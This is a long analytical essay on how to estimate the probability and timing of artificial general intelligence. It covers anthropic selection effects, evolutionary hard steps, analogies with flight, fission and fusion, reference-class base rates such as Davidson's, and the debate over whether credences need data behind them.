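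Self-indication has implications that are hard to accept. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all other evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. The same rule makes anyone who gives any initial chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us certain that we live in one. Some philosophers accept such results, but a rule that settles a question about biology almost regardless of the biology is a shaky basis for a forecast, so it is worth asking what we can conclude from the evidence without it.

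### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Selection guarantees that observers will find intelligence in their own ancestry, along with every step needed to reach it, but not that they will find clever animals in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve large central nervous systems, memory and tool use. The line leading to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split off about 100 million years ago, also use tools and recognise themselves in mirrors.

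Evolution got from a worm's nervous system to something like a crow's brain several times on Earth, which would be odd if it took astonishing luck. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this stretch of evolution was probably not extremely hard, and they think it is the one most relevant to designing AI.

Human intelligence could still have depended on luck in several ways that the evolutionary record doesn't reveal. Nervous systems evolved only once, so they might have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. The wormlike ancestor may have had some obscure feature that made later brains easy to extend. Something similar happened with eyes, which evolved separately in many lineages but all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that evolution can't extend to human-level intelligence, much as a chess program can beat any person at chess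 but be useless for everything else. No animal outside the human line has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, because humans occupied the niche first and drove the other hominids to extinction, and the first technological species on any planet might do the same.

In his slides, Shulman reduces the possibilities to three: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a worm, it may need a very lucky step after the crow or chimpanzee stage, or the worm's nervous system may itself have been the lucky step. Which one is true would matter a great deal to an AI developer, because only the second puts the hard problem near the end of the work. But we can't tell which from the existence of clever animals.

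### What the timing rules out

Life on Earth has had roughly 4.4 billion years, and the warming Sun will probably leave it about 1.1 billion more. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that the late arrival of intelligence suggests it is hard to evolve. Before looking at the record, we have no reason to expect the typical time for intelligence to evolve to be close to the lifetime of a planet, rather than vastly shorter or vastly longer. If it were vastly shorter, civilisations would usually appear early, and ours didn't. That leaves mostly the possibility that it is vastly longer and that Earth was lucky.

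The same dates also limit how many lucky steps there were. The economist Robin Hanson imagined someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and whose attempt you hear about only if it succeeds. Some of the locks would normally take ten or a hundred hours. But in the successful attempts, all the hard locks take about the same time, because you never hear about attempts in which one of them took long. Even a lock expected to take a million years would average 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts.

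Now call an evolutionary step hard if its expected time is longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. The chance of completing n such steps in sequence within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets like Earth that finish within 5.5 billion years, the share that finish within 4.4 billion is therefore

(4.4 / 5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ

With one hard step, 80 percent of the successful planets finish as early as Earth did. With seven, the share is 21 percent, as Hanson calculated, and with twenty it is about 1 percent. So Earth's history probably didn't contain dozens of hard steps, let alone thousands. Shulman estimates that there were between zero and seven. Under the model, it is also unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees split. He notes that human-level AI might therefore follow chimpanzee-level AI with little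 warning.

But the formula includes only the number of steps, not how hard each one is. A single step that evolution passes on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ fits Earth's dates as well as a step that it passes on one planet in ten. The timing is therefore evidence against a series of extremely unlikely steps, but it can't be evidence against a single one.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects do not cripple the evolution argument. The argument gets strong support under the self-indication assumption, while the results under the self-sampling assumption are mixed, with "perhaps moderate support". Their conclusion seems fair, as long as nobody mistakes it for an estimate of when AI will arrive. Even if intelligence evolved easily, the argument still needs the premise that engineers won't find the same problem extremely difficult, and evidence about evolution can't establish that premise.

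"How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" estimates the computing power engineers would need to rerun evolution on computers. To match within a year the work of all the nerve cells that have ever existed on Earth, a machine would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶, and computers were getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years. Engineers could skip much of what evolution wasted, such as the long arms races between parasites and immune systems, but the paper leaves open whether that would reduce the requirement by 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten. With the low estimate and the largest reduction, a desktop computer from the early 1990s would have been fast enough. With the high estimate and the smallest reduction, the hardware would arrive around 2166 at that rate. This range is so wide that it is of almost no use for forecasting,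 and it already assumes that intelligence evolved easily.

### The Wright brothers had the same birds as everyone else

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before any person managed it. Wilbur Wright reasoned the same way. In a 1909 legal deposition, reproduced in Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, he recalled how he and his brother Orville took up the problem in 1899. Ordinary people used flying as their standard example of the impossible, but the brothers thought that if thousands of animals with very different bodies flew every day, it was reasonable to suppose that a man might too. In May 1900 Wilbur wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man".

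A year later, by his own account, Wilbur told Orville that man would not fly for fifty years. *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* (Today in Science History) includes this confession and his remark that he had distrusted himself ever since. The brothers made the first powered flight on 17 December 1903 (Renstrom, 2003, *Wilbur & Orville Wright*). Wilbur had been right that flight was possible, but his estimate of how long it would take was about twenty times too long.

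Birds had long shown that flight was possible, but bad data held up the Wright brothers. Wilbur later guessed that ninety percent of the published science of flying was false. *The Beginning of Human Flight* describes how, after two years of experiments, the brothers decided that the standard tables of air pressure on wings were too inaccurate to design with. They built a small wind tunnel in 1901, tested more than a hundred surfaces in it over the winter and made their own tables, and in 1903 they flew. Watching birds could not have taught anyone that the standard tables were wrong, or that fixing them would take only one winter.

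Leonardo da Vinci filled a notebook with observations of birds around 1505. Birds proved to him, as they did to the Wright brothers, that heavier-than-air flight was possible. Because this evidence was equally available in 1505 and 1903, no one could have used it to work out which of those years was the more likely date for a working airplane. Similarly, the human brain proves that general intelligence can exist, but it proved this just as well in Turing's time as it does today.

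### Rutherford's moonshine and Fermi's ten percent

In 1932 Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge split the atom with a beam of protons. Each split released far more energy than the proton carried, so atoms undoubtedly held energy that people could release. The newspaper Reynolds's claimed Rutherford's authority for its report that this limitless energy might transform civilisation. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* quotes the newspaper's promise that the electrical power available to mankind might grow 160-fold. But in September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association that experiments had shown such hopes to be moonshine, according to the cabled report in the Evening Star's *MARSH OF SCIENCE* (1933).

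He had good reason to. Nearly all the protons in such a beam miss, so the machine uses much more energy than it releases, and nobody has made a power source that way. Rutherford's mistake, if he made one, was to judge the goal by the failure of the known method. The physicist Leo Szilard read of the speech in London and soon thought of a different method. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would spread by itself. Szilard spent years looking for such an element without success.

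At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin split uranium. Szilard's posthumous recollections include a conversation with the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi in New York early in 1939. Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if it means they might die of it. Within weeks, experiments showed that splitting uranium releases spare neutrons, and on 2 December 1942 Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago.

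Fermi's ten percent was largely about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. The main thing he didn't know was a fact of nature, how many neutrons fission releases, and most of his reason for doubt disappeared when experimenters measured it. He also had no known example in nature, as inventors of the airplane had in birds. Natural chain reactions had run in uranium ore in Gabon nearly two billion years earlier, but nobody knew that until 1972. Even so, a working reactor came about four years after the discovery of fission, while people had watched birds throughout human existence before they built an airplane.

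### The Sun as a proof of possibility

Fusion power had a better demonstration than either. The Sun runs on fusion, as Arthur Eddington proposed in 1920, and from 1952 there was also a man-made example, the hydrogen bomb, which releases energy by fusing light atoms. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over the first United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades.

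No controlled experiment released more fusion energy than it took to drive the reaction until 5 December 2022. That day, the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a capsule of fuel, which released 3.15 megajoules. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion energy equalled about one percent of the electricity used, before losses in converting heat back into electricity. No fusion plant was supplying a grid in 2026. Helion has agreed to supply Microsoft from 2028, whereas ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, is not scheduled to run on full fusion fuel until 2039, according to the timetable announced in 2024.

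The Sun was a poor guide to the difficulty of fusion power because it sustains fusion by means that engineers lack. It has 330,000 times the mass of the Earth, and the resulting gravity holds its fuel together. It also burns so slowly that a cubic metre of its core gives off about as much heat as a compost heap. A power station has to produce far more heat in far less space, without that gravity. AI may be hard to build for a similar reason, since evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to experiment on when it produced the brain. But engineers also have tools that evolution lacked, so AI may not be that hard, and the brain's existence is compatible with either possibility.

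These three cases were chosen to illustrate a point, so they don't show how common such outcomes are. Wilbur Wright's remark is famous because it turned out so wrong, and few people collect inventors' accurate predictions. A writer making a different point could choose three technologies that all arrived on schedule. But the cases do show that technologies demonstrated to be possible have taken very different lengths of time to build, so we can't work out the wait from the demonstration alone.

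### Does the lack of a barrier justify at least 1 percent?

Someone might accept all this and still think that possibility guarantees some minimum probability. The philosopher Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, gives a compact version. He was arguing that the risk of catastrophe from AI deserves urgent research, but his opening steps are only about arrival, and they concern artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans:

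1. No barrier in principle prevents superintelligence.
2. We shouldn't assume by default that society or politics will prevent it.
3. So it is just a matter of time.
4. We can't be confident that it is more than a decade away.
5. Reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1 percent chance within five years.

Premise 1 is plausible, though it goes a little beyond the brain, which is an example only of human intelligence. It would be surprising if the human brain, limited by the birth canal and diet, were the best thinker physics allows. Premise 2 is a reasonable default. Step 3 also assumes that superintelligence is technically feasible, but suppose it is.

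The first three steps don't include a date. A person could be certain that superintelligence will arrive and still spread the probability evenly over the next ten thousand years, which would give any five-year period a 0.05 percent chance. Step 4 introduces the date without support from the earlier steps. If "can't be confident" means that we should give at least a 1 percent chance to arrival within the decade, step 4 is already nearly the conclusion.

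The lack of a barrier is not enough by itself to justify giving AI a 1 percent chance by 2031. Physics also permits a crewed ship that travels at nearly the speed of light, but no sensible person gives that a 1 percent chance of being built by then. Chappell could fairly reply that the ship faces an enormous practical obstacle, the energy it would need, and that we know of nothing comparable for AI. But then the 1 percent rests on a judgement about practical obstacles, and anyone who makes that judgement has to say what is known about them.

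A commenter called fergusq, who describes himself as an AI researcher, made roughly this objection under Chappell's post. He argued that the chance of superintelligence arriving in any given decade should be put at "way less than 1%" until somebody produces specific evidence for that decade, and he saw little such evidence. He thought language models lack abilities that general intelligence requires, above all the ability to notice what they can't do and learn it efficiently. He also thought nearly all the ideas behind them are old, with the transformer design of 2017 as the only major exception. He recalled that the field seemed to be racing ahead in the 1840s, when people were excited about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, but the first general-purpose electronic computer came a century later.

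His starting point is right in one respect. Superintelligence can arrive for the first time in only one period, so at most a hundred five-year periods can each have a 1 percent chance of being when it does. Anyone who gives the next five years a 1 percent chance needs a reason to count them among that hundred. But "way less than 1%" per decade is also a strong claim. If every decade is equally likely, the claim implies either that the wait may well exceed a thousand years or that there is serious doubt whether superintelligence will ever arrive. Not knowing the date is no reason to think a wait of a thousand years more likely than one of two hundred.

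Chappell's answer improved on his original argument by giving a reason. He proposed that superintelligence is much more likely in decades that follow surprising progress in AI and in which a fair number of experts think it may be near. He thinks the present would clearly belong on a list, made at the end of history, of the hundred greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. If superintelligence is sure to arrive in one of those periods, and we have no idea which, there is a 1 percent chance that it arrives in the present one. He added that people in the 1840s could have reasoned the same way and still been about 99 percent sure of hitting an obstacle soon, and they did hit one.

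This is a reasonable way to reach 1 percent, but it depends on recent developments in AI. It would have failed in 1750, even though AI was just as possible in principle then. It also makes the dispute one about evidence. Let r be the chance that present methods are on a path to superintelligence, and q the chance that they get there within five years if they are. Present methods alone then contribute r × q to the total probability, which is 1 percent if r and q are both 10 percent. To stay far below that, fergusq must be very sure that present methods won't lead to superintelligence, or that they will take more than five years. David Mathers, another commenter, thought fergusq wasn't justified in being so sure about a hard question on which informed people disagree. The exchange took place in January 2026, eight months before GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, which makes a very low r harder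 to defend.

Mathers and Chappell agree that nothing in principle prevents AGI, but Mathers's rough estimate of its probability is lower. He started from a 25 percent chance of AGI within a hundred years, or 2.5 percent a decade if spread evenly, and cut the next decade's share to a fifth of that, 0.5 percent. That is half the 1 percent that Chappell considers the lowest reasonable estimate for the next five years. Mathers thought even 0.5 percent was enough to worry about, given the stakes, and conceded that the 25 percent might be much too high.

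## The search for a base rate

Chappell got his 1 percent by choosing a reference class, the hundred greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science, and counting the present as one of them. If he had chosen the thousand greatest, he would have got 0.1 percent. Anyone who wants a base rate for AGI has to choose a reference class before counting anything.

### One man, two premiums

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in a passage from the 1876 edition of *The Logic of Chance*, reproduced in the blog post *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014). Suppose we want the chance that John Smith, aged fifty, will live to sixty-one. He has tuberculosis and comes from a northern country, so, like the new cancer drug, he belongs to several classes with different rates. Venn thought there were "no logical grounds of decision" for preferring one of these classes to the others.

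Venn went on to imagine John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, living in Madeira. He supposed that the island harms nine out of ten English people and benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. An insurer who has only the figures for the English will charge Smith a high premium, and one who has only the figures for tuberculosis will charge him a low one, though both have counted correctly. If people like him can choose, they will all pay the low premium. Both insurers' figures will then become inaccurate, because the English class will lose its healthiest members and the tuberculosis class will gain more of its least healthy ones.

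The obvious remedy is to collect separate figures for English people with tuberculosis. Venn recommended narrowing the class like this because its members then resemble the individual more closely, but only as long as enough cases remain to count. If an insurer narrows the class using everything known about John Smith, he is its only member, and because he is still alive, the insurer has no completed lifespans to count. Nobody has built AGI yet, so there are no cases to count there either, and any base rate has to come from a broader class whose members differ from AGI in ways that may matter.

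Venn thought of probabilities as frequencies in long series. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that some version of the reference class problem arises on every major interpretation of probability, and that treating probabilities as credences therefore doesn't avoid it. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees, and argues that the real question is which objective facts ought to constrain a credence. Joan can call her 5 percent a degree of belief, but she still has to decide which records should influence it. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but it doesn't claim that those tools solve it for a single case, such as the arrival of AGI.

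### Ambitious technologies with a serious field behind them

Davidson addresses the problem by using several reference classes. He estimates the annual chance of success that each class suggests, then weights the estimates by how relevant the classes seem. The estimates are for the first year of the effort to build AGI, which he dates from 1956, and the annual chance falls as years pass without success.

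The most relevant class, in his view, is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field is explicitly trying to build. He counted eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. Many of them appear in a supplement to his study, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*. Physicists didn't know about electrons in 1895, and by 1970 they had finished the standard model. They knew nothing of the strong nuclear force in 1930 and had an atomic bomb by 1945. The first commercial steam engine dates from 1712, and by 1860 steam engines generated 80 percent of US power.

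The supplement says it should ideally have gathered data on how often ambitious fields succeed, but instead it "simply" motivates the claim that they have often been very successful. A list of successes can't provide a success rate, however long it is. The durations are also less reliable than they look. Nobody in 1895 was trying to complete the standard model. The steam entry starts when the engine was already on sale, so it measures how long the technology took to spread. Powered flight took four years if counted from the Wright brothers' work in 1899, but almost four centuries if counted from Leonardo's notebook.

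Davidson therefore chose the annual chances for this class by judgement. He thinks it would be overconfident to give a serious field less than about a 3 percent chance of success in a hundred years of sustained work, which sets a lower bound of 1 in 3000 for the first year. His optimistic estimate, 1 in 50, assumes that AGI resembles the quicker successes and gives it an even chance within fifty years. His conservative estimate, 1 in 300, gives it a 25 percent chance within a century. This estimate allows that AGI may be unusually ambitious even for the list, and it includes a cut by a factor of 3, also chosen by judgement, because the list leaves out failed projects.

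### Technologies that transformed work, and open conjectures

Some people doubt that AGI is coming because its effects would be so enormous. Davidson turns their doubt into a number by asking how often any technology has transformed work and society. He assumes that this has happened twice (farming and the industrial revolution are the usual candidates). Two transformations in roughly ten thousand years would give an annual chance of 1 in 5000. But he also assumes that the chance in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress, and because most progress is recent, his figure is 1 in 130.

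This is an upper limit on the chance of AGI, because AGI is only one of the technologies that could transform work. The limit is soft, because the assumption about progress makes it nearly forty times higher than a plain count of years would. The count is also open to dispute, since Davidson says there may be no past examples with an impact comparable to AGI's.

Mathematical conjectures provide much better data. AI Impacts, a research group, looked at how long notable conjectures stay open, without explicitly selecting them for difficulty. It found that mathematicians have about a 1 in 170 chance of resolving an open conjecture in the next year. At that rate, half would still be open after about 118 years. The estimate includes conjectures that nobody has solved, so it avoids the main fault of the list of successful technologies.

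Davidson nevertheless considers this his least informative class, because he doubts that building AGI is much like settling a conjecture. Unlike a mathematician, who can work alone with a pencil, AI developers need money, chips and engineers. Mathematicians can also resolve a conjecture by disproving it, but a proof that nobody can build AGI would not count as its arrival.

He adds a check on his method. If scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies, and the method gave each a high chance, it would predict an implausible number of revolutions per decade. He expects, on average, less than half a technology from such a list to arrive in ten years, and derives an upper limit of 1 in 100 for AGI. A stricter version, which expects less than a quarter, gives 1 in 300. The check makes sense, but he guessed both the length of the list and the number of arrivals, and he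 puts very little weight on the exact results.

The table shows what these annual chances would imply for the fourteen years from 2027 to 2040 if each stayed constant. Davidson doesn't hold them constant, so the last column only shows how far apart the classes are.

| Class | Annual chance | Chance within 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| Serious field, lower bound | 1 in 3000 | 0.5% |
| Serious field, conservative estimate | 1 in 300 | 4.6% |
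| Serious field, optimistic estimate | 1 in 50 | 25% |
| Transformed work, upper limit | 1 in 130 | 10% |
| Ten technologies sought in 2020, looser upper limit | 1 in 100 | 13% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1 in 170 | 8% |

Joan's 5 percent is close to the conservative estimate. But the highest and lowest figures in the table come from the same class, so choosing a class hasn't removed most of the disagreement. Davidson calls all of these arguments "fairly weak" and thinks other people's numbers could reasonably differ from his by a factor of three or more.

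### Did experts judge it feasible?

Davidson's main class depends on the word "feasible", which he applies to a technology if a large proportion of experts say it will be possible eventually and a reasonable proportion say it may be possible within a number of decades. AGI meets both conditions, but it is unclear whether anyone can list the other technologies that did.

Counting past claims that a machine was possible can't give a base rate for possibility, because a machine that hasn't been built may still be built later. But the count could give a base rate for how often such machines are built by a deadline. If experts in 1920 judged a machine feasible and nobody had built it by 1970, it would count as a miss for a fifty-year deadline, whatever the reason.

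A base rate is hard to find because people forget failures. Suppose experts judged 100 technologies feasible and 30 of them arrived within fifty years. A historian finds 27 of the 30, because people still use them, but only 14 of the 70 that did not arrive. She counts 27 successes in 41 cases and reports a rate of 66 percent, when the true rate is 30 percent. To correct her figure, she would need to know how many failures she had missed, and she can't learn that from the cases she found.

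Davidson's supplement gives two reasons to think the bias is limited, though it claims only that they help to a small extent. One is that a field would soon give up on a hopeless project, so a long effort is itself a good sign. This argument has some merit, but alchemists tried to make gold for well over a thousand years. People judge that alchemy was never a serious science partly because it failed, so that judgment isn't a fully independent reason to set the example aside. Fusion power is a more awkward case, because it has a serious field and confident experts but no working power station after seventy years. The supplement doesn't include it among its examples.

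The supplement's other reason is that experts consider AGI feasible, which makes it more like the technologies that succeeded. That would help only if technologies that experts consider feasible succeed more often than others, and nobody can know whether they do without the missing data. The second condition in the definition is also a problem, because an expert who says that AGI may be possible within a few decades is already forecasting its timing. A person who gets a base rate from this class and then raises it because of an expert survey has counted some of the same opinions twice.

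### Lists that somebody wrote in advance

A researcher can avoid overlooking forgotten failures by starting from a list published before anyone knew the outcomes. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Pocket phones were on the list and arrived, but the artificial moons it included for lighting large areas at night did not. Richard Albright (2002) judged that fewer than half of the innovations had appeared in time, though about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had.

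If exactly half of the innovations had arrived over the 33 years, the constant annual chance would be about 2 percent, so the true figure for the whole list is a little lower. For computing and communications alone, it is nearly 5 percent. Venn's problem therefore arises within the study too, because AGI is both a technical innovation and a piece of computing, so either rate could apply.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) examined forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They found that the forecasts were quite accurate overall, and that those about gathering and processing information were markedly more accurate than those about technologies with physical effects. AGI is software, so both studies seem to be evidence for putting it in the more successful group.

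But the resemblance is limited. Making a pocket phone in 1967 largely meant making known components smaller and cheaper, and engineers could see how that might be done. AGI may need ideas that nobody has had. Kahn and Wiener also listed only things they thought very likely by a certain date, so AGI by 2040 belongs on such a list only for someone who already thinks it very likely, and even Peter gives it just 60 percent. The studies are better evidence about forecasters. If Kahn and Wiener meant anything like 90 percent by "very likely", they were overconfident.

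### Does AI extinction have a reference class?

The best-known objection to base rates in this field concerns human extinction caused by AI, not the arrival of AGI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not act on numerical estimates of that risk. They consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic: pointing to past frequencies, deriving the number from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

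Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a single correct reference class for estimating its probability from past frequencies, and that events differ in this respect only by degree. A coin toss is at one end of the scale. Car insurance comes next, where different sets of past data might give estimates that differ by 20 percent. Political events are further along. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested classes such as failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor put human extinction caused by AI well beyond that. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but in their view none of these provides any evidence about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose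 control of it.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to the large ones. Physics gives a rough estimate of how large an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI risk, which depends on technological progress and on how people govern AI. That leaves the forecaster's judgement, and they doubt that success in predicting ordinary events shows any skill at predicting extinction.

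They object to governments imposing burdensome restrictions on people because of a probability estimate that nobody can justify to those people. They don't object in principle to putting a probability on a unique event, or to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that numbers are useful even without a clear reference class. Everyone makes claims about the future, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who write of policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible". Readers interpret such words very differently. Hickman gives the example of two people, one who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10 percent. Both would worry more if AI helped somebody shut down the American power grid for a day. The optimist gives such an attack a 1 percent chance, and if it happened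 she would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The pessimist already thinks the attack 80 percent likely, so it would raise the estimate only from 10 percent to 10.2 percent.

The optimist's numbers are inconsistent. She gives a 1 percent chance of an attack and says the risk after one would be one in a thousand. That possibility alone adds one in a hundred thousand to the total risk, which is ten times her whole estimate. The mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if she had only called the risk negligible.

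Hickman also pointed to Metaculus's forecasts of whether Russia would invade Ukraine, another question with no obvious reference class. Forecasters put the probability at 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent by 11 February, while press commentary was still contradictory. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is only one example, and Hickman chose it knowing the outcome, but it shows people updating sensibly on evidence that no base rate would have contained. However, that evidence included troops visibly gathering at the border, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that little evidence of that quality exists about extinction.

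Her reply successfully defends stating numbers. On policy, she argues that officials should pay more attention to the warning signs forecasters identify while making their estimates than to the final figure. That is good advice, but it concedes a lot to critics who think the figure is unreliable.

### The same extinctions, three different rates

A year before that exchange, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff had tried to build the reference classes that Narayanan and Kapoor say don't exist. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff found that the probability of human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one chose and combined the classes.

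One of his classes shows how easily this happens. If superhuman AGI resembles a newly dominant species, we can ask what share of other species such newcomers wipe out. About half of all species of very large animals died out shortly after humans arrived, so if humans are the only newcomers in the class, the rate is 50 percent. But other great apes are intelligent too, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that they caused. Using the same extinctions, dividing the 50 percent by the eight living species of great ape gives 6 percent, and dividing it by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.1 percent.

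His other classes include threats such as asteroids and supernovae, for which the highest fifty-year estimate is 0.056 percent, and past inventions that seemed threatening, which give about 4 percent. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so this last figure depends heavily on the probability he assumed before looking at any cases. The overall estimate also depends on the method of averaging. The ordinary weighted average of his fifty-year figures is close to 4 percent, while a geometric average, which very small numbers pull down much further, is 0.03 percent.

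Critics call this sort of dispute "reference-class tennis", in which each side argues from its favourite class and nobody changes their mind. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. His results support the second point better than the first. They show that a high estimate comes mainly from comparing AGI with humans, but they don't provide a reason to accept that comparison.

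### What carries over to the arrival of AGI

For AI to cause human extinction, somebody must build a sufficiently powerful system, and that system must then cause the catastrophe. Freitas-Groff's reference classes mostly concern what happens once superhuman AGI exists, which is irrelevant to when it will exist. An estimate of arrival needs only the first step, for which there are many past cases of the right general kind. People have invented many technologies and failed to invent many others, whereas there is no past case of human extinction.

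Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts of AI milestones are more achievable and more meaningful than forecasts of extinction, because milestones are not unique or rare events, but they worry about how the milestones are defined. When they wrote, more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by scores in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96 percent but thought it meant little. A definition of AGI strict enough to matter makes the milestone harder to compare with earlier ones, so some of the original objection applies again. They also name the development of superintelligent AI as one of the uncertainties that past transformations can't resolve.

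Their complaint about theory applies here almost completely, because part of it was already about AGI. Several researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI will need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain, then assuming a figure for the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call these assumptions far more tenuous than those behind the asteroid estimates. They seem right, given how widely the estimates for rerunning evolution varied.

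The arrival of AGI belongs somewhere between Greece leaving the euro and human extinction on their scale. With rates held constant, Davidson's reference classes gave probabilities of AGI by 2040 ranging from 0.5 to 25 percent, a factor of about fifty. This spread is far larger than the 20 percent by which motor insurers might differ, and far smaller than the spread for extinction. The comparison is rough because Davidson picked classes that gave him a usable number, and someone with other interests could have picked classes that gave a wider range.

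We can apply Freitas-Groff's test by asking which class Joan and Peter each have to rely on. Several of Davidson's classes support Joan's 5 percent. Peter's 60 percent by 2040 would need a constant annual chance of about 6 percent, three times the most optimistic figure in the table. Only the computing entries on Kahn and Wiener's list come close, at nearly 5 percent. Peter could argue that AGI is like a pocket phone, but he would do better to argue from evidence of how near AI systems have come to AGI and how fast they are improving, instead of from a base rate. Davidson deliberately left out all such evidence.

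## Whether a probability needs data behind it

Suppose somebody has tossed a coin 10,000 times and got exactly 5,000 heads. Nobody has ever tossed a second coin, which may be weighted towards either side. Most people would give both coins a 50 percent chance of landing heads next time. If each coin then lands heads once, they should raise their estimate for the second coin but barely change it for the first.

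A rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century shows by how much. If a coin has landed heads h times in n tosses, and every degree of bias seemed equally likely at the start, the chance of heads on the next toss is

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads as the share of heads in the record after adding two imaginary tosses, one heads and one tails. It gives both coins a 50 percent chance at first. If each coin is then tossed once and lands heads, the estimate rises to 50.005 percent for the much-tossed coin and 66.7 percent for the previously untossed one.

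Joan's 5 percent and Peter's 60 percent for AGI by 2040 are more like estimates for the untossed coin, since no reference class determines either number. People disagree about whether Joan and Peter should state such numbers at all, and if so, in what form.

### Any uncertain belief can have a number

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected belief with betting in the 1920s and 1930s. Their argument, in its usual form, runs as follows:

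1. If a person has credence p in a claim, she should think p × $100 a fair price, whether she is buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise.
2. If her prices break the rules of probability, somebody can pick a set of tickets, each at a price she thinks fair, on which she loses money whatever happens.
3. It is irrational to have credences that expose her to such a loss.
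4. So her credences should obey the rules of probability.

Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Suppose Peter gives 60 percent to AGI by 2040 and 50 percent to no AGI by 2040. He will pay $60 for a ticket on AGI and $50 for a ticket on no AGI. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so he spends $110 to receive $100. If his two credences added up to 85 percent instead, a bookmaker would buy both tickets from him for $85 and collect $100. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved in 1955 that someone who obeys the rules is safe from any finite Dutch book.

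None of this requires data, and a person can price a ticket on the untossed coin as easily as one on the other coin. But the argument doesn't determine which price she should choose. Joan, at 5 and 95 percent, is as safe from a Dutch book as Peter would be at 60 and 40 or somebody else at 99 and 1.

In *Bayesian Mindset*, Holden Karnofsky uses the ticket to estimate a probability by asking the most he would pay for it and the least he would sell it for. When he considered whether fully self-driving cars would be on sale by 2030, he was sure that he wouldn't pay $80 for the ticket and wouldn't sell it for $20. His credence was therefore between 20 and 80 percent. He thought the midpoint, 50 percent, would be a reasonable place to start, although the imagined bets support only the range.

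The blogger Scott Alexander defended the same practice in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He holds that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and doesn't have to show how much anyone knows. Ordinary language works the same way. "No" is the right answer both to whether vaccines cause autism, which dozens of good studies have examined, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has ever proposed. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the answer can ask. Likewise, 50 percent is the right answer for the next toss of either coin.

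Even a made-up number can be useful, because people can do arithmetic with it. Suppose 1 percent of the women at a screening have breast cancer, and the test flags 80 percent of them and 9.6 percent of those without it. Doctors given these figures have tended to say that a woman with a positive result has about an 80 percent chance of cancer. The correct answer is 7.8 percent. A doctor who couldn't remember the 1 percent, guessed 3 percent and did the calculation would get 20 percent, which is wrong but far closer than 80 percent.

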